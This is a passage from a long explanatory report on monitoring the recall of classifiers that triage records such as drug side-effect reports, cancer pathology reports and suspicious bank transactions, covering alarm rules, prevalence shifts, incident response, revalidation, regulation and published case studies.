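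They describe their performance test as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance. But the test treats any loss as tolerable unless the data show otherwise, so finding no intolerable loss may only mean that there were too few labels. The same limitation applies to every alarm rule here. At 90% recall, the CUSUM takes 13 months on average to give an alarm, so a year without one doesn't show that recall is above 90%. To show that, the organisation needs the lower bound on recall described earlier.

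Testing the incoming data separately allows users to ignore harmless changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless changes should not trigger costly intervention, and points to sequential tests designed specifically to detect shifts that damage performance. *WATCH* (2025) proposes monitoring tests that remain valid no matter when the user stops testing. These tests are promising for systems with plentiful data, but they don't replace the monthly readings.

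### When the number of reportable cases changes

All the alarm limits so far assume 400 reportable cases a month. If that number changes, the low-priority miss rate can change even if the classifier works as before. In this table, the organisation still receives 20,000 records, and the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones.

| Month | Reportable | Flagged correctly | Misses | Low-priority miss rate | Recall |
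|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As constructed | 400 | 380 | 20 | 0.109% | 95% |
| Twice as many reportable cases | 800 | 760 | 40 | 0.222% | 95% |
| Half as many, and a worse classifier | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.108% | 90% |

In the second month the miss rate doubles, although recall is unchanged. If this continued, the three-miss rule would give a false alarm about every 16 months. In the third month the classifier misses twice the share of reportable cases, but the miss rate looks normal.

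Staff can correct for this with the confirmed flagged cases, which they already count every month. At 95% recall, there is one miss for every 19 cases flagged correctly. With 760 confirmed cases, staff would expect 40 misses in the pile and 0.89 in the sample, so the CUSUM's reference value should rise from 0.8 to about 1.6. Hospitals use a similar adjustment when they monitor surgical deaths. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version that scores each outcome by the patient's own risk. The alarm limit may also need to change from month to month. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends recalculating it, usually by simulation, to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

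Xu applies the same distinction to home loans. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers repay early, but the model may still rank them as well as before. Xu therefore takes the number of repayments as given and checks which loans were repaid. On 2016–2025 data, the monitor for the number of repayments passed its limit in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The main monitor for the relationship between scores and repayments stayed below its limit for both models. Under Xu's scheme, a team would adjust the predicted level when the first monitor passes its limit, and review the model only when the second does.

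Adjusting the level may still reduce recall. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested this on lung cancer patients. Their system used *conformal prediction*, which turns a score into a set of plausible outcomes large enough to include the true one for a chosen share of patients, here 90%. The system released patients without review if their set contained only two-year survival, and a person reviewed the rest. The 123 patients came from a group with a lower death rate than the training group, and 28 of them died within two years.

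The researchers kept the model fixed and shifted all its scores by one constant, so that the average score matched the new death rate. They then reset the threshold and measured the results on patients they had not used for either step. These results are averages for one of their two models over 200 random splits of the patients.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients sent for human review | 100% | 42.5% |
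| Sets that included the true outcome | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Deaths among patients sent for review (recall) | 100% | 61.0% |
| Released patients who died (low-priority miss rate) | none released | 14.8% |

The staff's workload fell by more than half and the usual quality measure barely changed, but the system released 39% of the patients who died. A constant shift in the scores keeps the patients in the same order, but it can move some of them across the threshold. With the second model, the shift had almost no effect. The evidence comes from one small, retrospective group, and each split reused the same patients, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

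The usual measure failed because most patients survived and so dominated the average. Li and colleagues show that if sets include the true outcome for a share 1 − α of all patients (the coverage), and a share π of patients have the event, the guaranteed recall is 1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative. For their patients, the guarantee is 56%. In the constructed month, where π is 2%, 90% coverage guarantees no recall, and guaranteeing 95% recall this way would require 99.9% coverage.

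Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share of them released to 1.7%, but required sending 95.6% of all patients for review. Such a threshold needs at least nine labelled events at the 90% level and at least 19 at the 95% level. At 2% prevalence, staff would have to label about 950 randomly chosen records to find 19 events.

An organisation that adjusts its classifier's scores after a change in prevalence should treat the adjustment as a version change and check recall again, even though the model is the same.

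### Choosing the triggers

The table gives a possible rule for each kind of trend in the constructed example.

| Trigger | Possible rule | Does it measure recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained fall in sample-based recall | CUSUM passes 2.5 | Yes |
| Sustained fall in known-case recall | 18 or more known misses in a six-month-old cohort, when 9 is normal | Yes, but only on cases discovered so far |
| Step after a version change | CUSUM restarted at 1.2 passes 2.5 | Yes, for the new version |
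| Decline in a subgroup | Two or more misses in 100 readings from that group | Yes, roughly, for that group |
| Repeated misses of one kind | Three with the same cause in a year's samples | No, it only warns |
| One severe miss | Any missed death | No, it only warns |
| Shift in flag rate or scores | Fewer than 1,485 or more than 1,715 flagged records | No, it only warns |

A sustained fall in recall is enough to justify revalidation. To describe a slow decline, staff can use the *Theil-Sen slope*, which is the median of the slopes between every pair of months. One odd month barely affects it. For the nine months above, the slope is 0.2 extra misses a month. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) used it in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* to follow malware classifiers over 30 months. On their main dataset, every method declined, even with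 monthly updates. Two other datasets showed no such decline, so an organisation can't assume a standard rate of deterioration.

Known-case recall raises an alarm more slowly, because staff have to compare cohorts at the same age. *CGR-CUSUM* compares hospitals by implant failures and shows how waiting for outcomes delays a signal. The chart that counted failures within a year signalled about a year later than charts that used each failure as it happened. The faster charts also flagged different hospitals, including one or two apparent false detections.

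Portuguese records are a twentieth of the total. If recall on them falls to 50%, overall recall is still about 93%, and the three-miss rule would take about 38 months to raise an alarm. If reviewers read 100 Portuguese records every month and raise an alarm at two misses, the alarm would take about 3.4 months, with a false alarm every 182 months. But doing this for ten languages would take 1,000 readings a month and produce a false alarm about every 18 months.

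Staff should also be careful about seeing a pattern in a handful of misses. If each miss is equally likely to be any of ten kinds, a year with five misses will include at least two of the same kind about 70% of the time, but at least three of the same kind only about 9% of the time. Three of the same kind is therefore a more sensible trigger. Staff need to settle the list of kinds beforehand, because almost any three misses have something in common.

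A single severe miss is weak evidence about recall. If one reportable case in twenty involves a death, a classifier with 95% recall misses about one death a month, and the sample will include such a miss about once every four years. Many organisations would still want to investigate it immediately, because the harm is serious and the cause may affect other records.

The number of flagged records is much easier to measure than recall. Chance alone usually moves the total of 1,600 by only about 38, so the limits in the table are three times that distance above and below 1,600. If the total varies more in practice, as it may after a product launch, staff should base the limits on past months instead. The most important failures may still barely change the total. If the classifier stops flagging 40 reportable cases, recall falls to 85% but the total drops only to 1,560. In the month with twice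 as many reportable cases, the total rises to about 1,955 with no change in recall.

Changes in the scores have the same weakness. Herzog and colleagues found that one malware detector's errors were concentrated among apps it treated as typical of its training data and classified with high confidence. A shift in scores is a good reason to read more records from the affected group, but stable scores are weak evidence about recall.

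Every trigger also adds false alarms. If an organisation runs four independent rules and each gives a false alarm every 100 months, it will get one about every 25 months. That rate may be acceptable if a warning leads only to extra reading, while a measured fall in recall leads to revalidation.

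## What should follow an alarm?

An alarm means that reviewers have found more misses than they would expect if recall were still acceptable, but it doesn't identify the cause. Staff should first confirm the misses and check the reviewers and data feeds. They can then contain the risk, find the cause, look back for earlier misses, revalidate the repaired classifier, and return to normal sampling when it meets criteria they set in advance. Containment comes before diagnosis because the classifier may keep missing reportable cases while staff look for the cause. In the constructed example, it misses about two a day at 85% recall.

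### Confirming the misses

In the nine-month example, the CUSUM passed its limit after seven misses, five of them in the last three months. If an adjudicator reversed one of the two misses in month nine, the CUSUM would be 1.6 instead of 2.6, and there would be no alarm. A second adjudicator who doesn't know about the alarm should re-read the recent misses, mixed with other records. Staff also need to check that the classifier set each record aside, because an error in matching records to scores can make a record look like a miss when it wasn't one. They should report confirmed cases immediately, without waiting for the investigation.

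A change in the reviewers can also cause an alarm. If better training raised their sensitivity from 60% to 90%, they would find 50% more misses even though the classifier hadn't changed. Their results on known cases before and after the training would show the rise in sensitivity.

The list that staff sample from can also be wrong. Almost a quarter of flagged records are reportable, so a software error that put just 100 of them on that low-priority list would add about 24 reportable cases to it. The miss rate in the sample would then be more than twice the true rate.

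### Containing the risk

The CIOMS remedy mentioned earlier is to review every case that the software classed as non-serious. Here, that would mean reading all the low-priority records, about 18,400 a month or 46 times the usual sample, until someone understands the fault.

Staff would need only one week of this to learn whether the alarm was probably false. A week's pile has about 4,300 records, which would include about 14 misses if recall had fallen to 85% and about 5 if it were still 95%. If the alarm was real, staff would have twice as many misses to study as nine months of sampling had produced.

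Once the misses show a pattern, staff can read less. Suppose recall fell because the classifier gives very low scores to complaints about a new product. The pile contains 800 such complaints each month, and they include 40 of the 60 misses. Another 15 misses are in the upper band, just under the threshold.

| What people read | Readings a month | Misses caught, of 60 | Readings per miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
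| The whole pile | 18,400 | 60 | 307 |
| The upper band | 1,840 | 15 | 123 |
| Complaints about the new product | 800 | 40 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold is often the easiest change to make, but here it would leave all 40 new misses in the pile.

If the trouble began with a new version, staff can go back to the old one straight away. They should first save the faulty version with its settings and logs, or they may never find out what went wrong. Article 73 of the EU's amended AI Act has a similar rule for providers of high-risk systems. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the amended act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

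### Finding the cause

Diagnosis is much easier if the organisation has kept an archive of a few hundred old records, with the original file, the text that the classifier received and the score it gave. Staff can then run four tests:

1. Score the archived text again. If the scores have changed, so has the model, the prompt or a setting. Language models may vary slightly from run to run, so staff need to know how much variation is normal.
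2. Extract the text again from the archived files, and compare each missed record's original with the text the classifier received. A difference points to a broken input. The missed records matter most here, because an archive can't reveal a fault in a channel that opened last month.
3. Ask the adjudicator whether the missed records were reportable under the previous rule. If they weren't, the rule has changed and the classifier is still following the old one.
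4. Compare the missed records with older reportable cases by product, language and source. If the first three tests found nothing and the misses are mostly of a new kind, the population has probably changed.

| Cause | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Changed model or prompt | Roll back to the earlier version |
| Broken input | Repair the feed and re-score the affected records |
| Changed reporting rule | Relabel old records under the new rule, then retrain the model or rewrite the prompt |
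| Changed population | Lower the threshold if the missed cases score just under it; otherwise retrain |

Two causes may occur together, for example when a company launches a product and a new complaint form in the same week, so staff should run all four tests even if the first gives a clear result.

Retraining needs labelled examples, and a month of reading complaints about the new product would supply only 40 reportable ones. The organisation might do better to send every complaint about that product to a person, whatever its score. Banks call an adjustment on top of a model's output an overlay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected.

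Withdrawing the classifier is appropriate if no available version meets the acceptance criteria, or if staff can't find the cause by a date they set at the start. People then have to read every item or return to the method they used before the classifier. This is expensive, so managers will be tempted to keep extending the deadline.

### Looking back

Containment protects only new records. If recall fell to 85% at the start of month seven, the classifier had missed about 180 reportable cases by the end of month nine, and the monthly samples had found five of them.

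The month after the CUSUM last stood at zero is a rough starting date for the look-back. Here it last stood at zero in month six, so the fall probably began in month seven, although with so few misses it could easily have begun earlier. A known cause, such as a product launch or software update, usually gives a better date.

It also reduces the number of records to read. The pile for the three months holds 55,200 records, but only 2,400 of them concern the new product, and these contain about 120 of the misses. The other 60 misses are spread through the remaining 52,800 records, or one in 880. Most organisations would leave those records unread, and they should say so when they report what the look-back covered.

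If the fault has no clear starting date, staff can work backwards, reading 100 records from the affected group in each earlier month until they reach a month whose sample contains no misses. If 5% of the group's records are misses, as with the new product, a sample of 100 has only about a 0.6% chance of containing none. But a sample with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 3%, so a milder version of the fault could have started earlier.

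### What a revalidation contains

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, validating a model means checking whether its design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. The guidance also recommends *effective challenge*, which means criticism from experts who have the skill and independence to judge the model and enough standing to get it changed.

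For a classifier that sorts records, the document should cover at least:

- the intended use, the reporting rule, and the exact version and threshold
- acceptance criteria that staff wrote down before seeing any results
- recall on new records, with its lower bound
- recall in the group where the fault appeared, and in other important groups
- the number of records that people would have to examine
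- the cause of the alarm, and evidence that the repair addressed it
- known limitations, and the name of the person who accepted the result.

The test of the repaired classifier should include the misses that raised the alarm, but it also needs other records. The misses are too few, and if staff used them in the repair, the classifier may have learned only those records. Comparing the old and new versions on the misses alone would also be unfair, because the old version failed on all of them by definition.

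Suppose a retrained version catches 40 of the 60 reportable cases that the old version missed, but misses 30 of the 340 that the old version caught. On the old misses alone, its recall is 67%, compared with zero for the old version. Across all 400 reportable cases, its recall is 350 / 400, or 87.5%, which is only slightly better than the old version's 85% and still below a 90% target.

The earlier calculations showed that testing on new records takes several thousand readings. If people are still reading every record for containment, the organisation needs no extra readings. It can run the repaired version on the same records without acting on its scores. Two weeks of intake would include about 187 reportable cases. To show recall above 90%, the repaired version could miss no more than 11 of them. If its true recall were 95%, it would have about a 77% chance of staying within that limit.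 Staff must not use these records to adjust the repaired version.

### Repairs under simulated drift

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested how often a small, quick repair works on a classifier that checks whether exchanges with a chatbot are safe. They left the classifier unchanged and added a small component that reads the classifier's internal state, estimates whether each verdict is wrong, and reverses the verdicts that are probably wrong. To simulate drift, they took ten categories of harmful material that the component had not seen in training and fed each into the traffic ten times, giving 100 episodes.

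After an alarm, the system obtained 300 labels and used them to update the component. It then tested the update on a separate block of 300 labels. The update passed if, compared with before the drift, recall had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the rate of blocking safe material had risen by no more than five points. If the update failed, the system could obtain another 300 labels and try again, up to a total of four attempts.

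| Label budget | Episodes repaired, of 100 |
|---|---:|
| First attempt only, 300 labels | 64 |
| Up to four attempts, 1,200 labels | 79 |
| As many labels as the dataset could supply (1,817 to 3,720) | 87 |

The label counts in the table exclude the test block. With the test block included, the four-attempt budget used a median of 600 labels per episode and at most 1,500.

These figures probably overstate how much the updates helped. Recall was higher after the update in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, and the median change was 1.4 points. The old component may already have been close enough to the standard in many episodes. The test was also imprecise, with a standard error on recall of 3 to 7 points against a tolerance of 5. The maximum of 1,500 labels implies that all four attempts used the same test block, which would have given a poor update several chances to pass by luck.

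When updating the component failed, the system's last resort was to retrain the classifier itself. Sandoval and Topcu tried this on one episode in which 3,720 labels had produced no improvement. Retraining raised the classifier's own recall by about 6 points, but in four of five runs it also blocked too much safe material, which a revalidation that measured only recall would have missed. It met the standard in all five runs only after they also refitted the component.

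The researchers also introduced several harmful categories one after another, resetting the alarm after each repair to treat the new mixture of traffic as normal. In two of the five sequences, a later category caused no alarm. The system obtained labels only after an alarm, so nobody could check whether this material was harmless. Monthly random sampling avoids this gap because people review samples even when no alarm has gone off.

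The drift was artificial, and the repair tests used one classifier and one English dataset. A language model supplied the labels, and 300 of those would cost much less than 300 expert readings. Harmful material was also far more common in those tests than reportable cases are here. A random sample of 300 records from the constructed month's intake would contain about six reportable cases, too few to test any repair.

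### Returning to normal sampling

The organisation should decide when to reduce its reading before an alarm occurs, because afterwards everyone will want the extra work to end. For the constructed example, it might require that:

- staff have identified the cause and tested the repair
- the repaired version has passed revalidation
- staff have finished the look-back and confirmed that every late report reached the authority
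- reviewers have then read 1,300 records a month for three months, without finding five or more misses in any month.

A classifier with 95% recall would meet the last condition about 96% of the time, but one still at 85% would meet it about 20% of the time, so the condition shouldn't replace revalidation.

When normal sampling resumes, staff should restart the CUSUM with its original reference value. Sandoval and Topcu instead reset the reference value to recent results.

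### What rules and guidance require

The EU's AI Act and the main rules and guidance on AI in medicines and banking mostly call for organisations to match their monitoring to the risk. None of them prescribes monthly checks, blind re-review or a minimum recall.

In drug safety, CIOMS advises organisations to review their approach to risk at regular intervals and whenever the system's performance changes, but it doesn't specify an interval. Its report is expert consensus and isn't legally binding. The report also describes the European Medicines Agency's distinction between AI with "high patient risk", which affects patient safety, and AI with "high regulatory impact", which substantially influences regulators' decisions. A classifier that sorts side-effect reports could well have high patient risk. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions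 about drugs. FDA guidance recommends methods but doesn't bind companies.

For medical devices that use AI, US law allows a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Software that only sorts complaints is usually not a medical device, so the rule seldom applies to it. An organisation could still borrow the idea by agreeing in advance how far staff may lower a threshold and what they must test before retraining. Similarly, under the EU act, a change that the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification.

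In April 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk management, replacing the main 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. According to the Federal Reserve, the frequency of monitoring depends on the type of model, its importance and the availability of new data. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't directly cover a bank's use of a large language model to sort transactions. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another of the regulators, says the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

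Article 72 of the EU act comes closest to requiring the kind of monitoring described here. Providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and follow a written monitoring plan. An organisation that builds a classifier for its own use can count as a provider. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan, which may set more specific expectations.

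Many classifiers that sort records may not be high-risk under the act. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that prioritises emergency calls but doesn't mention software that sorts side-effect reports, device complaints or suspicious transactions. CIOMS says companies will probably need to assess drug-safety systems carefully, case by case.

The act's timetable changed in July 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made this change and cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

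The postponement doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the article's monitoring duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. This probably has little practical effect for now, because the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when those requirements start, unless their design later changes significantly. A major redesign after an alarm could therefore bring an older classifier under the act.

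## What has re-reading found where it has been tried?

Most published results come from tests that organisations ran before they relied on a classifier. A few come from one-off audits, and two organisations, U.S. Bank and Pinterest, measured repeatedly. None of these organisations did monthly blind re-reviews of randomly chosen low-priority records, and none clearly documented a fall in recall that re-reading caught. British Columbia's cancer registry came closest on blinding, but its experts read only reports that older software had flagged. U.S. Bank came closest on repetition. It tested transactions just below its alert limits for about five years before it stopped, and in one of those years it found that half of them needed reporting.

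These cases support different claims. A pre-launch test measures one version of a classifier on records from that time, and an audit measures a system in use once. An organisation must measure repeatedly to see a decline.

### Running a model beside human screeners

Drug companies search medical journals for signs that their products cause harm. At AstraZeneca, safety teams sort thousands of articles by hand to decide which need review. *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company tested a model for this job before accepting it. The model and the usual teams screened articles in parallel under real working conditions. The researchers judged the model mainly on recall, because the biggest risk was missing a safety signal.

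The model's recall was comparable to the teams'. AstraZeneca accepted the model only for products where the test had shown *non-inferiority*, meaning that the data ruled out a recall worse than the teams' by more than a margin set in advance. This condition is hard to meet for a product that few articles mention. If the model and the team both have a recall of 80% and the margin is 10 percentage points, a standard calculation shows that roughly 200 relevant articles are needed for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. A product with 20 relevant articles a year would take a decade to reach that number.

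A result of "as good as the human team" depends on how good the team is, and it can hide cases that both the team and the classifier missed. Suppose that in the constructed month, each finds 320 of the 400 reportable cases, and 290 of these are the same. Together they have found 350. Measured against those 350, each appears to have a recall of 91%, although the true figure is 80%. Reviewers can find the other 50 cases only by reading records that both set aside.

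Glaser, Raghu and colleagues ran a much smaller test at the drug company GSK, described in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*. They gave a commercial language model 89 abstracts that a specialist had already assessed, and it recognised all 25 that described a reportable adverse event. A perfect score on only 25 cases shows that recall is above about 89%. The model also found all seven articles with information about pregnancy, which shows only that recall on those is above about 65%. The test treated the specialist's earlier verdicts as correct, so it couldn't reveal anything the specialist had missed. The researchers see an opportunity to move away from human review of every article over time, but 89 abstracts are too few to justify that.

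### The Swedish test

The Swedish Medical Products Agency assesses serious reports of suspected side effects first, so a report of a serious event may have to wait if the sender didn't mark it as serious. Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues trained models to recognise serious reports from their text alone (*BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, 2023). CIOMS lists the agency's triage among the AI systems in routine use, but this study tested the models before launch.

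After freezing the models, the researchers tested them on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, of which 1,170 were serious. The best model caught 66% of the serious ones and missed about 400. Its recall had averaged 69.5% on earlier reports, but a difference of this size could be due to chance. The researchers left out reports about Covid-19 vaccines, whose numbers rose rapidly from early 2021. That was reasonable for comparing models, but it removed the largest change in the incoming reports, so the test gives little evidence of how recall would change during such a surge.

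In a second test, two experienced assessors read 200 reports without seeing the agency's earlier verdict. They had only the text the model was given.

| Reader | Serious reports recognised, of 93 | Other reports called serious, of 107 | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessor 1 | 72 | 23 | 77% |
| Assessor 2 | 69 | 16 | 74% |
| Best model | 61 | 11 | 66% |

Bergman and colleagues describe the model as close to human level, which is fair if missed reports and false alarms matter equally. But the model missed 32 serious reports, while the two assessors missed 21 and 24. Part of the gap comes from where the researchers set the threshold. The model raised fewer false alarms than either assessor, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more serious reports. Each recall figure has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points.

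The results are harder to interpret because the agency never downgrades a report that arrives marked as serious, even if nothing in the text supports that label. In several cases, the assessors and the models both disagreed with the label, so some of these "misses" were probably correct decisions. The recall of all three readers may therefore be higher than the table shows.

Staff already give priority to reports marked as serious, so the model helps only with serious reports that arrive without that mark. Its overall recall of 66% doesn't measure how many of those the model catches.

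### Reports that a deployed filter had rejected

Cancer registries count every cancer in a state or province. Laboratories send them pathology reports, and staff pick out those that describe a reportable cancer. Since November 2023, the Kentucky Cancer Registry has filtered reports from most of its laboratories with a classifier trained in Seattle. The classifier had been 98.6% accurate on Seattle's reports, but in Kentucky it flagged too many reports that didn't describe a reportable cancer.

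Hands, Huang and colleagues (*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, 2026) trained a replacement model on Kentucky's own reports. They compared the two models on 418,166 reports held out from training.

| | Seattle model | Kentucky model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reportable reports missed | 1.0% (about 1,550) | 0.3% (about 460) |
| Other reports flagged | 18.3% (about 48,000) | 9.7% (about 26,000) |

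The replacement is clearly better on this test, but the comparison suffers from the verification bias described earlier. The Seattle model had rejected about half of the test reports, some 209,000. Nobody had read them, and the researchers counted them all as non-reportable. The Kentucky model flagged about 9,600 of these (4.6%), and each counted as a false alarm, even if it was a real cancer that the Seattle model had missed.

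Many of the other reports had reached the staff only because the Seattle model flagged them. It couldn't have missed any of those, so its true miss rate is probably above 1%.

The researchers also had two specialists re-read 600 of the test reports, half labelled reportable and half from the rest. The specialists had not assigned the original labels, and each read every report in full, working independently. A third person settled their disagreements. This is close to the procedure for blind re-review, although its purpose was to check the labels.

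The specialists judged 39.8% of the 600 reports reportable, compared with 50% according to the labels. At least 61 of the 300 "reportable" labels were therefore wrong, and the number is higher if the specialists also found reportable cases in the other half. The labels erred towards "reportable" because, in the registry's usual process, one person sorts the reports quickly and tries to keep anything that might be a cancer.

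These wrong labels affect the model's measured precision much more than its recall. If a fifth of the reports labelled reportable are not, but all 460 that the Kentucky model missed are, its recall on the labelled reports falls only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Reports that both models rejected create more doubt. The researchers drew the 300 non-reportable reports at random, so about 240 would have come from the Seattle model's rejects. Even if the specialists found no reportable case in those 240, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.25% by the rule of three, or about 2,600 of the 209,000. Measuring the filter's recall would require reading many more reports from that group.

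Recall also varies between cancers, which the overall figure doesn't show. The Kentucky model missed 0.01% of reports linked to breast cancer and 0.05% of those linked to lung cancer, the two most common cancers in the data. Its highest miss rates were for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue and gum. To monitor these, a registry would have to reserve readings for them, as in the earlier example of Portuguese records.

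Hands and colleagues also show how false alarms increased as recall rose. They trained versions of the classifier with different penalties for misses. Compared with the version that had no extra penalty, the one they chose caught about 3,200 more reportable reports and raised about 20,000 more false alarms, or about six for each extra report caught. The next setting would have caught perhaps 150 more reports and raised about 8,000 more false alarms, or more than 50 for each extra report. They rejected it because they had decided to keep the false-positive rate under 10%.

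### An audit of a model in use

British Columbia's cancer registry has used eMaRC, a rule-based program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, since 2020. Because eMaRC flagged many non-reportable reports, the registry added language models. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, describe how it audits them:

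1. Staff draw a random sample of reports that eMaRC flagged.
2. Experts classify each report under the national and international guidelines, without knowing how eMaRC or the language models had classified it.
3. The language models classify the same reports.
4. Staff test whether the performance of the models and the experts differs by less than two percentage points.

The researchers borrowed this design from clinical trials that test whether two treatments are equivalent. They assumed that experts are 98% accurate and wanted a 97.5% chance of confirming equivalence if it was real. The usual formula then gives a sample of 1,506 reports.

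A public registry could manage that amount of reading, which would be useful if the sample came from a low-priority pile. In the constructed month, finding no misses among 1,506 low-priority records would show that recall is above 91%.

However, the registry drew its sample entirely from reports that eMaRC had flagged, so the sample could reveal cancers that the language models wrongly discarded but not those that eMaRC had already rejected. If eMaRC caught 95% of reportable cancers and the models kept 98% of those, the two together would catch about 93%, but this kind of audit would measure only the 98%.

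The two-point margin also guarantees less than it seems to, because it applies to accuracy rather than recall. Suppose that 100 of the 1,506 reports are reportable. A model that misses 15 of them and makes no other mistakes disagrees with the experts on 1% of reports, but its recall is 85%. If 1,000 of the reports were reportable, the same 15 misses would mean a recall of 98.5%. An organisation that borrows this design should set the margin for recall and calculate the sample size from the expected number of reportable cases.

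Gondara and colleagues say the audit helps them find discrepancies in the system and intervene earlier, so it is the best example of blind re-reading helping an organisation manage a classifier already in use. However, a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean the classifier's performance has declined.

The registry had also tested its models separately. In *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, a combination of models identified 98% of the truly reportable reports. According to *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), the registry's experts and developers had agreed to keep false negatives below 2%. The two figures are consistent if the 2% is a share of reportable cases. A different organisation might read the same target as a share of discarded records, which in the constructed month would allow 368 misses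 and a recall of 51%. The denominator therefore needs to be specified in the target.

### Repeated checks at a bank and a platform

U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests from 2007 to April 2012. The tests found unreported suspicious activity for years but led to little change, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report.

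These results were clear enough to show the bank that it had a problem, even without a CUSUM or a confidence interval. Lower limits would have meant more alerts to investigate, and the bank had only about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The compliance chief removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The bank's regulator had recommended an independent check of the monitoring software, but the employee who managed the software wrote the validations himself. An organisation can avoid this failure by sending the monthly results to someone who doesn't control the reviewers' budget.

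The tests also missed entire groups of transactions, because they covered only those just under the limits.

- For 90 days after an alert on an account, the software suppressed further alerts from the same monitoring rules, however suspicious the activity looked. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.
- Money transfers that non-customers made at the bank's branches never entered the software. A later look-back over six months found more than $12 million in suspicious transactions through the money transmitter involved.
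- In June 2013, wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers raised alerts, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity.

The first two groups were outside the sampling frame, and the third consisted of flagged records that nobody read. The look-back attributed 1,528 late reports, covering over $318 million, to the suppressed alerts. The full number of missed reports was probably much larger, because the look-back examined mainly six-month periods and the limits had been in place since at least 2009.

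For the reasons given earlier, nobody can calculate the bank's recall from these figures. FinCEN doesn't describe any blinding, and the bank used fixed rules rather than an AI classifier. Even so, the case is the clearest evidence that people can regularly re-read discarded records for years, find serious problems and still not fix them.

Pinterest's estimates of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, described earlier, are the nearest equivalent on an online platform, but they don't measure recall. If that share falls, the classifiers may have improved, or users may have posted less rule-breaking content. To separate these explanations, Pinterest would have to combine the estimate with a count of what it had caught.

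### How many cases do people miss?

A classifier with 80% recall might still be better than the people it replaced. At AstraZeneca, the model's recall was comparable to the teams', while in the Swedish test people did better. Results from legal review suggest that some software does better than people.

Studies suggest that legal reviewers find about 50% to 60% of the relevant documents on average. In an experiment Grossman and Cormack published in 2011, two kinds of software did at least as well as people who read every document, with a small fraction of the effort.

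They point out that most software in the same series of public tests did worse, so these results don't apply to every product. They also have a commercial interest, because they hold trademarks on the method they recommend. As of June 2020, they knew of no independent evaluation of the commercial products that claimed to use similar methods.

Keyword searches usually did worse than either. In three years of the same tests, their average recall was 57%, 22% and 24%. Searchers also overestimate how much they have found. In a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly, most participants believed they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%. So an organisation shouldn't judge a classifier against its staff's own estimate of how much they used to catch.

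Grossman and Cormack warn that a good result at one stage can hide losses at another. In a lawsuit over Biomet hip implants, lawyers used keywords to discard documents before applying software to the rest. The keywords had an estimated recall of about 60%, which means this step discarded about four in ten relevant documents. The court nevertheless concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". If the software and the human reviewers had each then found 85% of the relevant documents that reached them, the whole process would have found 43% of all relevant documents.

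The gap between 64% and 100% recall in the Redgrave study, described earlier, is another reason a comparison between people and software should state which stages it covers.

### The cases compared

| Case | Kind of evidence | Who read, and what was hidden | Records | Estimated recall | Was a decline caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Test before launch | Safety teams, working in parallel with the model | Articles from routine literature screening | Comparable to the teams | No, test ended at acceptance |
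| GSK | Small test before launch | One specialist, before the model ran | 89 abstracts, 25 with an adverse event | 100%; above 89% at 95% confidence | No, single test |
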